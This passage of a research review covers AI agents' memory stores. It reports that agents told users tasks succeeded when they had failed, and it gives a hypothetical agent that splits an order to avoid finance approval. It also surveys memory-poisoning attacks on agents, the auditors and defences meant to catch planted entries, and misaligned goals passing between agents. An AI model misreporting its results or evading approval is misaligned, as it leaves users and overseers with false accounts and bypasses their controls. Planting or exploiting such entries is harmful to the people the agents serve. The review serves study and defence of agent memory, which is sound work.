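4. Models judge the same note again using the larger set, and the researchers compare the two verdicts.

Write $\mathcal{O}(m)$ for the requirements of note $m$, $E$ for the available passages and $\ell(o, E)$ for the verdict on one requirement. The note passes only if every requirement does:

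$$Y(m,E) = \mathbf{1}\left[\forall o \in \mathcal{O}(m),\ \ell(o,E) = \text{supported}\right]$$

Two model assessors answer separately whether the passages establish each requirement and whether they refute it, so missing evidence doesn't count against the note. If the assessors disagree, another model decides without knowing which assessor gave which answer.

Liu and Zhao applied the method to 400 unedited notes about conversations from two public test collections. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 per cent of the notes in the first collection and 51 per cent in the second. The wider search found support for about 60 per cent of these notes, so an insufficient citation often did not mean that the model had invented the note. Overall, 79.5 per cent of the notes in the first collection and 77 per cent in the second had full support.

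A valid note can look unsupported when its evidence is spread across the history and the model cites only part of it. Suppose a purchasing agent notes that Delmar sells brackets at £2 with free delivery, but cites only Monday's message, which gives the price. The delivery terms were in a message from the previous Friday. A reviewer who followed the citation would conclude that the agent made up the free delivery and might delete a correct entry.

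The opposite mistake is harder to catch. In one of the conversations, Tim says that he is now learning the violin, and elsewhere that he has been playing the piano for about four months. The note records that he has been learning the violin for about four months. It passed the check against its own citations and failed only when the search brought in more of the history. Sam was still learning to draw and was frustrated with a new phone, but the note attached the frustration to the drawing. Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy and had supportive friends, but her note describes her as actively building the academy with their support. A reviewer who searched the transcript for each phrase in these notes would find something relevant every time.

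After the wider search, 78 of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, about one in five, were unsupported or contradicted. This is an estimate, because a search that adds at most 12 passages can miss the relevant one. The verdicts also come mainly from models, although in a sample they matched human reviewers' verdicts 96 per cent of the time.

Liu and Zhao then tested whether an AI auditor could reject the bad notes before they reached the store. Auditors that saw more of the history were much less likely to reject valid notes with incomplete citations. Gemma accepted 58 per cent of those notes when it had only the citations and 95.5 per cent when it had the wider history. But across three models and three ways of checking, the auditors let through 59 to 90 per cent of the 78 bad notes.

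A further experiment helps explain why. The researchers paired invalid notes with passages that made them plausible without supporting them, as in Tim's case, and a Qwen auditor accepted 65 to 88 per cent. When they replaced those passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, it accepted at most 10 per cent. So the facts used to build a false note make it more persuasive. Longer checklists didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked auditors to confirm four more statements, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent.

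### Repetition and luck as evidence

Agents also write general lessons from their work, and a lesson can be wrong even when every event behind it happened. One cause is counting the same evidence several times. If five agents note that Delmar ships within two days, they may have checked five deliveries or all read the same old leaflet. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) use the term "false promotion" for storing a claim that the evidence doesn't justify. Their program, GovMem, groups observations that share a source, a prompt or a tool, so that it doesn't count them as independent evidence. It then looks for counterevidence, checks how widely the claim applies, and either stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

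On synthetic data, 59.7 per cent of the claims stored by a rule that counted repetitions were false promotions, compared with 4 per cent for GovMem, which sent about 15 per cent of the candidates to human review. But Qi and colleagues designed those data around the signals that GovMem uses. They also tested it on 120 candidate notes from their own project's records, which people had labelled. There, false promotions fell from 37.1 per cent under a simpler rule based on sources and scope to 3.2 per cent under GovMem. However, GovMem sent 69 per cent of the candidates to human review and stored only 45 per cent of the good notes on its own. Sending every candidate with related sources to a person did about as well on false promotions and required review of 49 per cent of the candidates.

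The results were worse on records from other people's coding agents. Reviewers examined 133 candidate notes and judged none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an earlier check for signs of verification, but the evidence was mostly routine test output, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. Qi and colleagues picked these candidates because they were likely to cause trouble, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents write bad notes in general. It does show that an unverified note can pass a check for signs of verification. The two reviewers initially gave the same label to only 59 per cent of the candidates, mainly because they disagreed about whether to reject a suspicious note or keep it for further review.

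Chance is another source of bad lessons. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 synthetic tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. In the main test, an agent had sensibly chosen the more reliable tool, but the run failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the failed result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

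Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Six models showed a clear effect, the largest in Qwen 3.8 Max, which chose the worse tool in 39.1 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool. Part of the effect may be reasonable caution, since a recent failure can indicate a continuing fault. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points where the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 where the log left this open.

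These lessons would be hard to fault from their text alone. One by Grok 4.7 included the advice "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check," which sounds like sensible engineering. Only a reader who checked the log would see that the tool that had just failed had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs, against 119 for the alternative. Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name wouldn't have exposed the harmful ones either. After such failures, the name appeared in none of Grok 4.7's lessons, which did harm, but in 67 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's, which did not.

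Better instructions reduced the problem. The rate fell to 7.5 per cent when Nakayashiki asked the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1 per cent with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and allowed the model to recommend no change. Neither instruction worked for every affected model. The experiment tested one lesson, read once, in an artificial setting, and didn't test whether the instructions would also stop agents from learning that a tool had really broken.

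### What notes reveal without the record

Notes preserve a rough picture of the user. *MemAudit* reconstructed simulated users' hidden profiles from an agent's store, using 50 users with 31 characteristics each, and a model scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. Two systems that write condensed notes scored 0.61. A store of complete transcripts scored only 0.62, so condensing lost very little of this kind of information. The transcripts themselves were hard to interpret because the users revealed their characteristics only indirectly, while the agent helped them with ordinary tasks.

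Users' preferences about how they wanted to be helped scored 0.76 to 0.77 in these stores, whereas particular past events scored 0.42 to 0.45. The target for an event usually included what it had led to, and a store could keep the event but lose that link. Reading only the five entries that the agent's own search returned lowered the overall scores to between 0.47 and 0.54, so a reviewer who samples a store through that search will miss some of its contents. One system's store was also too large for the reading model to take in at once, with an average of 471 long entries per user, and its full-store score was 0.13.

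Someone with only the notes can therefore learn roughly what the user is like and which claims the agent has available to act on, but can't reliably tell whether a claim began as the user's decision or the assistant's idea. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, an AI auditor tried to do this from the stores of four memory systems, using pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted a suggestion. It recovered the difference in 14 per cent of pairs with LangMem, 24 per cent with Mem0, 63 per cent with MemOS and 94 per cent with A-Mem, which had kept the original exchange in the case the researchers describe.

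To check a note about consent, conditions, timing or whether a plan was carried out, a reviewer needs the raw record alongside it. The cited passage alone isn't enough, as the example of Tim's violin shows. To check a lesson, the reviewer also needs the results of earlier runs. Some judgement remains even with all the evidence. With the complete conversations, the auditor could tell whether the user had accepted in only 81 per cent of the pairs.

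## Experiments on whether a reader can spot a bad entry

The false notes described so far were the agent's own mistakes. Entries planted by an outsider are harder to spot because the outsider wants them to look ordinary. A few researchers have tested whether human reviewers can spot them, and many more have tested AI auditors. Both miss some planted entries and reject some sound ones.

### What human reviewers kept

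*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes close to an overseer reading a memory store. At least three people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, judged each of 240 planted entries and 240 clean ones from matching tasks. Nobody saw both versions of the same task or knew which kind of entry they were reading. Along with each entry, reviewers saw the agent's role, a neutral policy on what it should remember, and the source context that the test allowed.

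Reviewers rated whether they would keep each entry as a normal, useful and properly authorised memory "without escalating it for review". The scale ran from 1 (clearly inappropriate or manipulative) to 5 (clearly normal and relevant), with 3 for uncertain. Reviewers were instructed to consider where the entry came from, whether it was relevant to the agent's work, and whether it seemed to introduce an unauthorised rule, but they were not asked to look for attacks. An entry counted as kept if its median rating was at least 4.

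Reviewers kept 80.4 per cent of the planted entries and 88.7 per cent of the clean ones, rejecting about 47 planted entries and 27 clean ones. Planted entries scored only 0.11 points lower on average. With samples of this size, the true difference between the two rates could be from about 2 to 15 percentage points, on a rough calculation that treats the entries as independent.

Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between reviewers was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most planted entries were accepted because several reviewers independently thought they looked fine. A larger panel of similar people probably wouldn't have caught many more.

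In the same study, reviewers kept between 2 and 55 per cent of the entries planted by six earlier attack methods, depending on the method and the setting. So people can reject most planted entries when they are conspicuous, and the 80.4 per cent applies to much more plausible ones. The reviewers were also unfamiliar with the agents' work. A buyer who remembered that finance had turned Delmar down would reject "Delmar: approved" at once, but a buyer skimming a long list might read each entry less carefully than someone paid to judge one at a time.

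### Ten planted entries in a store of a thousand

Half the entries in the test were planted, whereas in a real store nearly all of them would be clean. Suppose a store holds 1,000 entries, of which 10 are planted, and reviewers reject entries at the rates that Zou and colleagues measured. They would reject 19.6 per cent of the planted entries, or about 2, and 11.3 per cent of the 990 clean ones, or about 112. Write $p$ for the share of entries that are planted, and $r_p$ and $r_c$ for the rates at which reviewers reject planted and clean entries. The share of rejected entries that are planted is

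$$\frac{p\,r_p}{p\,r_p+(1-p)\,r_c}=\frac{0.01\times0.196}{0.01\times0.196+0.99\times0.113}\approx 0.017$$

Under 2 per cent of the rejected entries would be planted, compared with 1 per cent of the whole store. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that an entry is planted, and approval is even weaker evidence that it isn't, since about 0.9 per cent of the entries reviewers kept would be planted.

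The calculation assumes that:

- the rejection rates stay the same when planted entries are rare, though people who hardly ever find one may stop looking hard
- the planted entries are as plausible as those in the study
- the clean entries resemble the study's clean ones
- at least three people judge every entry, which means 3,000 judgements or more for this store.

The 10 planted entries are only an illustration. A rejection in the study meant that the entry should go to further review, so someone would have to review the 112 clean entries, but they would not necessarily be lost.

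Better detection alone would still leave most rejections wrong. If reviewers caught all 10 planted entries but still rejected 112 clean ones, only 8 per cent of the rejected entries would be planted ones. At the study's detection rate, reviewers would have to reject no more than about 2 of the 990 clean entries for at least half of their rejections to be right.

Knowing the source of each entry can help the reader judge the entry against its context, which the reviewers in the study could already do to some extent. It can also narrow the search. Suppose a log records which entries the agent took from outside text, such as emails and web pages, and that 50 of the 1,000 entries did, including all 10 planted ones. Reviewers who read only those 50, and judged them no more accurately than before, would reject about 2 planted entries and 5 clean ones.

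| What reviewers read | Planted entries rejected | Clean entries rejected | Share of rejections that are planted | Planted entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 entries, at the study's rates | 2 of 10 | 112 of 990 | 1.7% | 8 |
| All 1,000 entries, if reviewers caught every planted one | 10 of 10 | 112 of 990 | 8% | 0 |
| Only the 50 entries from outside text, at the study's rates | 2 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 30% | 8 |

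Narrowing the search makes each rejection much stronger evidence that the entry was planted, and with only 50 entries, the overseer could check every one with the person or department it concerns. The reviewers don't get better at recognising planted entries, since they would still accept 8 of the 10 on reading alone. The narrower search also fails if the log has the wrong source for an entry.

### Why an entry can look harmless alone

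Whether a memory entry does harm depends on what the agent is doing when it retrieves it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note that tells an agent to "always prioritize urgent-looking emails". When a phishing email arrives, the note leads the agent to favour the attacker's message. A reviewer who reads the note before then can't see that email, and nothing in the note's wording is false or improper.

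Whether an entry is dangerous can depend on the agent's tools as well as the request. *PerMIT* (2026), a design in which a community of users vouches for entries, describes an entry that is dangerous when an agent uses one tool and harmless when it uses another. If the reviewers all use only the second tool, they will approve the entry in good faith, so even a careful panel can give the wrong answer for someone else's agent.

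To judge an entry fully, a reader would have to imagine every situation in which the agent might retrieve it and what else the agent might retrieve at the same time, and nobody does that for a thousand entries. An AI auditor has an advantage because it can run at the moment of retrieval, when the request and the other entries are known.

### What AI auditors catch and discard

The simplest AI auditor is a model that reads the entries the agent has just retrieved and removes any that seem suspicious. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*. They told it to act as a security analyst, remove manipulative, toxic or incoherent content, and keep legitimate information. The auditor then passed what was left to the agent.

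A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, compares entries instead. For each request, it retrieves several entries, four by default. A model then writes out, separately for each entry, the reasoning that would follow from relying on it, and reduces that reasoning to a chain of things and relations, $\hat\rho_i$. A scoring function $\mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}$ measures how far each chain departs from the whole set of chains $\hat P$, and the agent receives only the entries whose chains stay within a threshold $\tau$:

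$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{val}}=\{m_i \mid \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\hat\rho_i,\hat P)\le\tau\}$$

In the phishing example, most of the retrieved entries would lead the agent to treat the email normally, and the planted one would stand out because it leads the agent to do something else. A-MemGuard also saves each rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent later proposes a plan that resembles a lesson, it has to reconsider the plan.

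Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of auditor on an agent that looks up hospital records. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with two retrieval methods. With no defence, every attack succeeded. With a simple AI auditor, every attack succeeded in three of the four set-ups, and 72 per cent did in the fourth. With A-MemGuard, between 6 and 36 per cent succeeded. The abstract reports a reduction of over 95 per cent, which fits the retrieval of planted entries, the first stage of the attack, better than the final outcome. On a question-answering task the improvement was smaller, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 28–54 per cent to 18–43 per cent.

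The comparison requires at least two retrieved entries, so *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, had to skip validation whenever the agent retrieved only one. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of retrieved entries from two to eight, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 42 to 4 per cent. The comparison also depends on most of the retrieved entries being sound. If three of an agent's four notes about Delmar carelessly repeat "approved" and the fourth records finance's refusal, the correct note is the outlier. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes a related objection, that planted entries can be numerous enough to become the norm.

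Wei and colleagues measured how their defence, A-MemGuard, affected accuracy on ordinary tasks. On the hospital-records agent, its effect ranged from a 12-point drop to a 1-point gain, while a simple auditor lowered accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points. An overseer can't tell from these figures how many good entries were thrown out, because an agent can often do a task without one of its notes.

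*MAFIA* (2026) tested the published A-MemGuard code on GPT-5.4-mini, again with hospital records. A-MemGuard judged the top four entries retrieved for each of 103 requests, and an entry counted again each time a request retrieved it. It flagged 72 to 81 per cent of the planted entries retrieved and 41 to 48 per cent of the clean ones. It caught far more planted entries than the human reviewers did, but it was still less than twice as likely to flag a planted entry as a clean one, about the same ratio as for the reviewers. If those rates held in the store of 1,000, it would flag 7 or 8 of the 10 planted entries and more than 400 clean ones.

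Liu and colleagues reran both auditors on newer models, against an attack that plants entries in advance. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish under one of the study's two retrieval methods. The hospital records come from two public datasets, eICU and MIMIC-III.

| Model and task | No defence | Simple AI auditor | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, eICU records | 100% | 100% | 65% |
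| GPT-5.4-mini, MIMIC-III records | 100% | 38% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, question answering | 60% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eICU records | 63% | 47% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MIMIC-III records | 38% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, question answering | 80% | 66% | 62% |

The same auditor can be nearly useless on one task and nearly perfect on another. Its effect on ordinary work also varies widely. With GPT-5.4-mini on the eICU records, turning on the simple auditor raised accuracy from 71 to 80 per cent with one retrieval method but lowered it from 75 to 51 with the other. The rise is doubtful because the two figures may come from different sets of questions. The accuracy without the auditor, 70.83 per cent, fits 17 correct answers out of 24, while the accuracy with it, 79.68 per cent, fits 149 out of 187.

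With Liu and colleagues' own defence, DREAM, at most 4 per cent of attacks succeeded in these six set-ups. DREAM adds small random changes to each entry's vector and gradually lowers the priority of entries that respond abnormally, without reading any of them. Developers tend to get good results from their own defences, as Wei and colleagues did with A-MemGuard, so DREAM needs an outside test too. Even if it passes one, a low priority score would give a human overseer little idea of what was wrong with an entry.

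Wrongful discards can go unnoticed when developers check only accuracy. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four memory defences on traffic that contained no attacks, and none had a detectable effect on accuracy. But one of them, a reranker that judges memories before the agent uses them, dropped 2.2 per cent of the memories it judged and withheld memory from 14.9 per cent of the questions. A person checked 50 of the drops by hand and found only 2 justified. Two other defences, sanitisation and a provenance check, never acted on this traffic.

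An auditor can also search a store after an attack is discovered. The *MemAudit* system, which is unrelated to the profile test of the same name, ranks entries partly by replay and partly by how they relate to other entries, then deletes the worst. On question answering, it cut the share of successful attacks from 70 per cent to zero with GPT-4o and from 70 to 10 per cent with a DeepSeek model. Deleting the same number of entries at random was less effective. This kind of auditor has an advantage over an ordinary reader because it already has examples of the attack working.

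Auditors also face difficulty when no outsider is involved. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that, with an AI auditor, the share of runs in which a later agent inherited and acted on a misaligned goal fell from 71 to 34 per cent.

### What helps a reader

If an entry's wording is a poor guide, a reader needs information from outside the entry. The most studied kind is provenance, the record of where the entry came from. *MemLineage* (2026) explains why wording can be no help at all. When an agent summarises outside text that contains a planted claim, the entry is a genuine summary in the agent's own style, so without a record of its source, nobody can distinguish it from a summary of harmless text.

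*SMSR* (2026) has each authorised component attach a cryptographic signature to whatever it writes, and the agent ignores unsigned entries. In tests with 15 scenarios per set-up, this stopped every attack that used unsigned entries without lowering the agent's performance on ordinary work. With a filter that looked for suspicious wording, 87 to 100 per cent of the unsigned attacks succeeded. The signature check did not stop planted entries that an authorised component had signed. With a second safeguard, which relies on random samples of the retrieved entries, 37.8 per cent of the signed attacks still succeeded, and performance on ordinary work fell from 90 to 85 per cent.

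The purchasing agent's entry would carry a valid signature, because the agent itself wrote "Delmar is an approved supplier" after reading the small print. As *Proof-of-Execution Memory* points out, a signature proves who wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. A useful provenance record would therefore have to trace the entry back to the email. Patterns across many entries can also help. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated planting shows up in metadata, the information stored about entries, which defences that look only at content ignore. A reader checking entries one at a time would miss these patterns too.

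Comparing a memory store with an earlier version shows the reader which entries to check. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares copies from before and after a session to find which entries the session added or changed. It also follows planted content into later sessions, because an agent that acts on a bad entry may write new notes based on it or rewrite a correct entry to include it. An overseer who deletes the original may therefore leave these later entries in place. Comparing versions would list them, but only if the overseer has a copy from before the first bad session, and it would also list every legitimate change. If the purchasing agent edits 15 entries on a normal day, the reader has to find the Delmar entry among 15 entries instead of 1,000, but must still decide which one is wrong.

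The raw record lets them decide, as it did for the agent's own errors. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes checking entries against what happened instead of judging them by how they look. That exposes invented events, such as an approval that finance never gave, but it is less conclusive when the agent accurately copied a false claim, as it did from Delmar's email. The record would then agree with the entry, since the email did tell purchasing systems to list the firm as approved. A reader would have to notice that a supplier can't approve itself, or ask finance.

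Some systems keep this evidence attached to the entry so that readers don't have to reassemble it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that stores an agent's skills in versions, links each field to the runs that support it, and withdraws a skill from search if someone deletes a run it cites. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a checker's verdicts, confidence scores and links to conflicting entries alongside each memory. In all 16 settings tested, agents using it completed more tasks than agents using an established memory system, by between 2.4 and 7.9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from keeping the verdicts instead of filtering once. This is evidence that such labels help agents, but the reviewer test didn't include them, so it doesn't show whether they also help people read a store.

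Zou and colleagues measured what happens when several of these aids work together, though with software doing the checking. They measured harm as the increase in unmet task requirements compared with a clean store, on a scale where 1 means that every requirement fails. For the kind of planted entry that the human reviewers mostly kept, average harm was 0.479 with no defence. A filter on incoming text lowered it to 0.442, and MemAudit, the replay-based auditor, lowered it to 0.261. Provenance checks, a confirmation step and a causal audit together lowered it to 0.210, which is still more than two-fifths of the harm with no defence, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 0.059.

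## Experiments on whether agents act on what their notes say

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument assumed that an agent acts on the sentences stored in its memory. Experiments from 2026 support this assumption for some kinds of entry and cast doubt on it for others. In these experiments, researchers changed an agent's memory and observed what it did next. Investigators can use the same method to find the entry behind a harmful act.

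### Raw records mattered more than lessons

The broadest test, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 language models and four published systems that improve an agent only through its memory, without changing the model's weights. ExpeL collects lessons and records of successful runs in a practice phase. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a short store of heuristics and solved problems as it works. ReasoningBank gives the agent only condensed notes; Nakayashiki used its instructions to study lessons from bad luck. G-Memory serves a team of agents and keeps both notes and raw records. The nine test environments included factual questions, competition mathematics, tasks on simulated websites, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

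The researchers damaged the memory just before the agent used it:

| Memory | Damage | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Emptied | The heading that introduces the examples, with nothing under it |
| Raw records | Shuffled | The steps of each past run in random order |
| Raw records | Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks |
| Condensed notes | Emptied | The heading alone |
| Condensed notes | Corrupted | The notes with key parts altered |
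| Condensed notes | Irrelevant | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Condensed notes | Filler | Strings of symbols |

If the agent then completes fewer tasks, it was relying on whatever the researchers damaged. Outside factual questions, damage to the raw records usually hurt a great deal, and damage to the notes usually didn't. These are some of the results for G-Memory on 134 ALFWorld tasks, using a large Qwen model:

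| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4% |
| Records of the team's own runs emptied | 71.6% |
| Supplied example records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Condensed notes replaced with filler | 77.6% |

The agents completed one fewer task out of 134 when every note was replaced with symbols. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records cut success from 75.4 to 47 per cent. ExpeL, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 53 on a set of search questions with its memory intact and between 47 and 56 when its notes were damaged in different ways.

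Access to raw records can't fully explain why agents ignored what their notes said, because the same thing happened with ReasoningBank, which supplies no raw records. Removing its notes lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with corrupted notes, irrelevant notes or filler left success about the same, and sometimes slightly higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the notes helped because of superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. Across six Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, success rose with size, but the agents remained much more sensitive to damage to the raw records than to the notes.

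### Three proposed causes

The notes themselves may be poor. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks on which an agent succeeded without notes and failed with them. Sometimes the notes distracted the agent from the user's request. In other cases it trusted an assumption that no longer matched the page, or drew a conclusion without checking. Distraction accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of these failures with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19 to 45 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent followed a note that advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and failed. Without notes, it opened the order and gave the right amount.

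Such cases complicate the main result, because the notes changed what the agent did. If notes help in some runs and mislead the agent in others, damaging them can change the outcomes of individual runs without changing the average success rate.

Notes may also have little effect because of how models process long prompts. Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompts into system instructions, notes, raw records and the record of the current task. They estimated each part's influence from how sensitive the model's output was to that part's tokens. The notes had little influence at any stage of the computation, the raw records had a moderate and steady influence, and the current task dominated the later stages. The estimates cover only Qwen models and rely on an approximation to save computing power.

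Finally, a model may not need its memory. Damaging either the notes or the raw records had little effect on a Qwen model's scores on two sets of questions that require several facts. With damaged memory, its score went from 62 to between 63 and 65 on the first set, and from 48 to between 43 and 47 on the second.

An overseer could be misled by reading the wrong part of the memory. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes include the lesson "get three quotes before ordering", but its memory also supplies records of four past orders in which it bought from the first supplier it found. A reviewer who read only the lesson would expect three quotes, but the agent would more likely do what it did in those four orders. Editing the lesson might not change what the agent does, and if a bad lesson were deleted, the agent could still imitate the run that the lesson came from.

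### Lessons compared with facts and goals

The result doesn't extend to everything an agent stores. Most of the notes were lessons about how to do a task, such as refining a search that returns the wrong person. A capable model has already learned much of that in training, but its training can't include facts such as finance having turned Delmar down.

The damage was also easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues describe corruption as altering key parts of a note, for instance by reversing a cause, but the example they print has error markers scattered through readable advice. An agent that ignores a note full of error markers may still follow a false note that reads normally, which is the kind an outsider would plant.

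*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that depended on information from an earlier task. For example, a user identified two people as the review panel in one task and later asked for a meeting with "my review panel". Agents without the earlier task succeeded in 7 per cent of such requests, compared with 99 per cent for agents with a memory file they had written themselves. Notes clearly guide an agent's actions when they supply a fact that it needs and can't get elsewhere.

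Standing goals also seem to have a strong influence. In most of Das and colleagues' runs without an auditor, a later agent inherited and acted on a misaligned goal. This is compatible with the results for lessons, because a lesson often repeats what the agent would have done anyway, whereas the model can't fill in a goal from general knowledge. The measures also differ. An agent can complete its task while pursuing another goal. For example, a purchasing agent that splits an order to avoid finance still delivers the brackets. A test of task success would miss both the split order and any influence of the note that caused it. None of these studies compared lessons, facts and goals within the same agent, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

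Until someone runs that comparison, an overseer has more reason to worry about a false fact or an unauthorised goal in an agent's notes than about a bad lesson. For the same reason, a lesson such as "always check with finance" is weak evidence that the agent will check.

### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

An agent can also follow its memory too closely. Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail, and tested what happened when the version changed without warning. In one case, the calendar service renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the current definition of the tool, which listed "guests", but wrote "attendees" as it had before. The service ignored the unknown field and created the event without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled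 the event.

Six models carried out the same final tasks with no earlier experience, with experience on the current version, or with experience on the other version:

| How the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the documentation leaves out what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Only from the documentation, which explains the number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
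| Only from the documentation, which lists the fields and values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| From the tool definition in front of it | 100% | 100% | 49% |

Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs, while agents without experience searched in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. When experienced agents failed despite complete documentation, they reported success in 347 of 348 cases. A note based on such a report would wrongly record another success for the old method.

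Out-of-date experience reduced agents' success less when they had a memory file than when they had the whole earlier conversation. On tasks that required the earlier information, agents with the conversation succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the experience was valid and 47 per cent when it was out of date. For agents with a memory file, the figures were 99 and 72 per cent. These agents also searched the documentation more often. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that raw records influence agents more strongly than notes, although Xu and colleagues didn't test why the difference arose.

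Such notes are hard to catch in an audit because they were correct when the agent wrote them, so checking them against past sessions would confirm them. A reviewer has to know that the service has changed. The reviewer could then search a readable store for the old field or value, which between 60 and 73 per cent of the memory files recorded.

Giving the agent a version number and an update notice raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction to read back the saved result and correct any mistake raised it to 91 per cent, but the agent needed 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 when its experience was valid. Where an instruction appears also matters. Agents told in the system prompt to check the documentation did so in only 4 per cent of final tasks, but they all did so when the same instruction came with the request.

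Xu and colleagues also found that researchers can hide the problem by writing the agent's history themselves. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46 per cent of the time after doing the earlier task on their own, and 88 per cent after reading a hand-written history in which an agent made the call and then read back the result. Without the read-back in the history, success was 58 per cent. The agents copied the check along with the mistake, with 84 per cent reading back their own result after the history that included it, compared with 30 per cent after their own earlier task.

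An experiment that uses tidy, invented memories may therefore make agents look safer than they are. The services in this study were artificial too, and all six models ran in a minimal agent program. Results also varied widely between models. Qwen3.8-Flash always read back its results and always succeeded when the documentation was complete and the tools had typed definitions, whereas MiniMax-M3 succeeded in only 5 per cent of cases with out-of-date experience.

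### Old facts that win against new ones

An agent may act on an outdated fact even when the current one is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift. Better retrieval can't fix it, because the agent has already retrieved the current fact.

To separate the two problems, Fan and colleagues used a test that supplies all the evidence needed for each question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. AI judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these failures were state drift, the largest category, or 44 per cent of the failures and about 5 per cent of all questions. The researchers treat their rates as upper limits because human annotators tended to attribute fewer failures to drift than the judges did.

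Drift was much more common in StateMemBench, a set of 234 invented conversations in which Fan and colleagues revised facts, rules and decisions over many sessions. In one type of case, a user gives a figure and another that depends on it, and later changes the first. An agent that repeats the second figure without recalculating it answers wrongly. With the full conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15 per cent of the questions correctly. In 64 per cent of cases, it gave the specific wrong answer that the researchers had predicted for a model that lost track of the changes. They designed the conversations to catch this failure, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

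An overseer who finds the right fact in a store therefore can't assume that the agent will use it. Suppose one entry in the purchasing agent's memory sets the limit for orders without finance approval at £500 and a newer one lowers it to £200. If the agent retrieves both, it may still spend £450 without approval. Adding a correction is safer if the old entry is also withheld from the agent. Fan and colleagues' memory system, StateMem, marks replaced entries and keeps them for auditing, but leaves them out of the text the model answers from. With the same DeepSeek model, it raised accuracy from 15 to 36 per cent, so most answers were still wrong.

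Fan and colleagues also asked models to write out how each relevant value had changed before answering. On 60 of their test cases, accuracy was 32 to 67 percentage points higher than with six ordinary memory and retrieval systems. The required structure accounted for 15 to 32 of those points, and having the model first write an extract of the relevant information accounted for the rest. An overseer could see from this history which value the model had treated as current, though a written explanation can leave out what drove an answer.

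### Tracing a harmful act back to an entry

In the experiments so far, researchers changed an agent's memory and looked for a change in its behaviour. After something has gone wrong, an investigator has to work back from the behaviour to the memory entry that led to it. They can do this by replaying the run with one entry removed at a time. If the harmful act stops, the missing entry probably contributed.

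The replay-based auditor *MemAudit* builds a full procedure around this idea:

1. It collects harmful events. Each consists of a request $q^*$, the harmful output $y^*$ and the entries $R^*$ that the agent retrieved.
2. For each retrieved entry, it removes the entry from the store, runs the retrieval and the agent again, and scores the new output for harm.
3. It compares entries across the whole store, looking for those that contradict others on the same subject.
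4. It combines the two results into one score, deletes the entries that rank highest and tests the agent again.

Let $h$ be the harm score, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the agent. The influence of entry $m_i$ on one event is

$$\text{CMIS}(m_i)=h(q^*,y^*)-h\big(q^*,f(q^*,R(q^*,M\setminus\{m_i\}))\big)$$

where $M$ is the store and $R$ retrieves entries from it. The score is 1 if removing the entry prevents the harm and 0 if the harm happens anyway. With several events, *MemAudit* adds up the scores. The measure of contradiction is

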